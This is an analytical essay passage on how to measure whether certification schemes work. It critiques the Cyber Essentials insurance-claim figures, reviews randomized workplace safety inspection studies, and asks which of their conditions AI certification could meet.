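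In October 2024, the minister for cyber security, Feryal Clark, said the government could now prove that the Cyber Essentials scheme worked. She said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations with a certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without one. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, reports 92% fewer claims in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. That could be a different measure, because one organisation can make several claims.

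The evaluation that DSIT published on the day of Clark's speech gives a lower figure, 80% fewer claims, based on data from 2022. It compares certified organisations with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. Clark did not say how many organisations or claims the 92% covers, which year it refers to or what kind of organisations were in the comparison group. The two figures may come from different years.

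Without the number of claims, readers cannot tell how precise either figure is. If 5,000 certified organisations made 4 claims and 1,000 uncertified ones made 10, the rates would be 0.8 and 10 per thousand, a difference of 92%. But with so few claims, the true difference could be anywhere from about 72% to 98% because of chance alone, so 80% and 92% could easily describe the same effect.

The larger problem is self-selection. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or fewer than 1%, held a certificate in February 2024. Those organisations may have been unusually careful before they were certified. DSIT acknowledges this possibility, partly because certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections anyway.

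Self-selection could explain the whole 92% only if organisations that choose certification were already about 12.5 times less likely to claim (1 ÷ 0.08). For the 80% figure, they would need to have been five times less likely. Such large differences are possible, but they would be surprising if the organisations were otherwise similar. The scheme may therefore prevent some claims, but these figures don't show how many.

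The insurance could also affect the comparison. Certification can come with cyber insurance at no extra cost, whereas uncertified organisations with the same policy may have bought it because they thought an attack was likely. Some certified organisations may forget that they are insured and never claim. Either would widen the gap in claims even if the scheme prevented no attacks.

The evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not count attacks, because they can be rare and organisations may not disclose them. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the protections worked against common threats. But the organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident about their understanding of security, so confidence is a poor substitute for a count of attacks.

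The evaluators had also considered collecting data from organisations before certification and again at least a year later. They chose a comparison group instead, partly because it was quicker. In December 2025 the government still had no data on whether certified organisations had reported incidents in the previous year, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*), and it continued to rely on insurance data.

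### What random inspections added

Researchers have had more success studying workplace safety inspections, because agencies chose some of the workplaces at random. Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or complaint. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that inspected workplaces may therefore differ from others in ways researchers cannot observe, which can make ordinary comparisons highly inaccurate. With random selection, a workplace's recent problems do not affect its chance of being inspected.

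Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. They counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are hurt at work. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.5% and their cost by 26%, according to the Department of Labor's review of the study. The study found no effect on sales, employment or the firms' survival.

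Despite the word "randomized" in the title, the Department of Labor classifies the study as nonexperimental and its evidence as "moderate". The researchers knew which firms the agency had drawn but didn't have the list it had drawn them from, so they had to find comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and other characteristics. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more convincing.

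The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to decide which of many especially dangerous workplaces to inspect, and a later study had the full list of those workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports results for 13,251 workplaces. Those selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work in the year of the inspection and the next three.

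Only about 80% of the selected workplaces received an inspection, so the effect of an actual inspection was larger:

effect of an inspection = effect of being selected ÷ share inspected = 3% ÷ 0.8 ≈ 4%

The p-value was 0.07, so Arnold Ventures calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The estimated effect may also be too low, because within the following three years inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated that each randomly allocated inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The two estimates may differ because the later one covers a longer period and treats those extra inspections differently. The paper also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where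 inspections were likely to help most.

Certification bodies cannot impose fines as inspectors can, so these studies do not show that a certificate would reduce injuries. They do show that measuring a modest effect takes a lot of data. Even with more than 13,000 workplaces, a fall of 3% could have been due to chance.

### Which of these conditions AI can meet

Several things made these studies possible, and AI has some of them already.

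| What researchers needed | Where they found it | The position for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of failure | Contract rules for rating defects, insurance claims, injuries that keep people off work | Definitions conflict, but companies could agree on one for a narrow task |
| A measure of size or use | Lines of code, number of insured organisations, number of workplaces | Companies can count conversations or decisions, but seldom publish the totals |
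| A record from outside the organisation | Customers, insurers and government agencies | Mostly news reports and complaints so far; insurers and regulators could provide more |
| An independent rating of the process | Outside assessors and certification bodies | Available through ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, while many maturity ratings rely on surveys of managers |
| A fair comparison | Matching or a lottery | Possible through random or staggered starts |

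The software study is the easiest to copy. A shop and its chatbot supplier could write severity levels into their contract and review each other's ratings. Conversations or decisions would be a better measure of size than lines of code, because a language model's answers depend mainly on its training and instructions. For some purposes, AI has an advantage over a factory, because a shop can keep its chatbot's conversations and audit them later, while most near misses in a factory leave no record.

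#### Models that keep changing

The software company worked on the same system, in the same programming language, for 20 years. If a shop's supplier replaced its model every six months, the shop would use 24 models in the 12 years the company took to get from level 1 to level 3. Researchers would therefore learn little about a shop's processes from a long study of that shop alone, and would have to compare shops that used the same model.

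Defects are also less straightforward to fix in a chatbot than in conventional software. Correcting a wrong formula fixes every calculation that uses it, but a chatbot may answer a question correctly after a change and still get a reworded version wrong. The number of defects in a chatbot therefore has no clear meaning, though testers can still measure its failures per thousand conversations.

#### Use without a clear specification

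The software company could compare its product with written requirements, but Harter and colleagues found that better processes helped less when those requirements were vague. In tests before acceptance, the estimated share of severe defects fell from 64% at level 1 to 47% at level 5 for projects with clear requirements, but only from 63% to 59% for those with vague ones. For defects found in use, the clarity of the requirements did not significantly change the benefit of better processes.

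The evidence from software applies better to narrow tasks, such as explaining a shop's returns policy, than to open-ended ones. Users of a general-purpose chatbot may ask for anything from a recipe to legal advice, and a company cannot write down the right answer to every request.

#### Harm to people outside the organisation

Workers' compensation records are useful because employees usually know when they are hurt at work and can claim compensation. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a CV tool may not know it, so a study based on claims would miss the failure.

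Insurance records could also lead companies to focus on failures that lose them money and neglect those that harm customers. Suppose a shop insures itself against its chatbot's mistakes. The shop can claim when the chatbot refunds too much, but not when the chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, because then the customer loses the money. A programme that prevented only excessive refunds could halve the shop's claims without helping its customers.

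#### A lottery for AI certificates

Public bodies could create a fair comparison when they pay for certificates or choose whom to inspect. IASME reports that a funded programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations obtain Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. If a similar programme for AI had more eligible applicants than places, it could select among them by lottery and follow both those selected and those not selected. It would need to keep the full list of applicants, which the researchers in California lacked. A regulator that relies on complaints, as New York City's has for its hiring law, could inspect some employers at random.

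Such a programme would have to be large if it relied on insurance claims. Suppose 10 in 1,000 organisations normally make a claim each year. Researchers would need about 1,000 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 92% fall in claims, and about 183,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 9% fall, the size of the later estimate for safety inspections. They would need far fewer if they audited the organisations' AI systems directly, because wrong answers are much more common than insurance claims.
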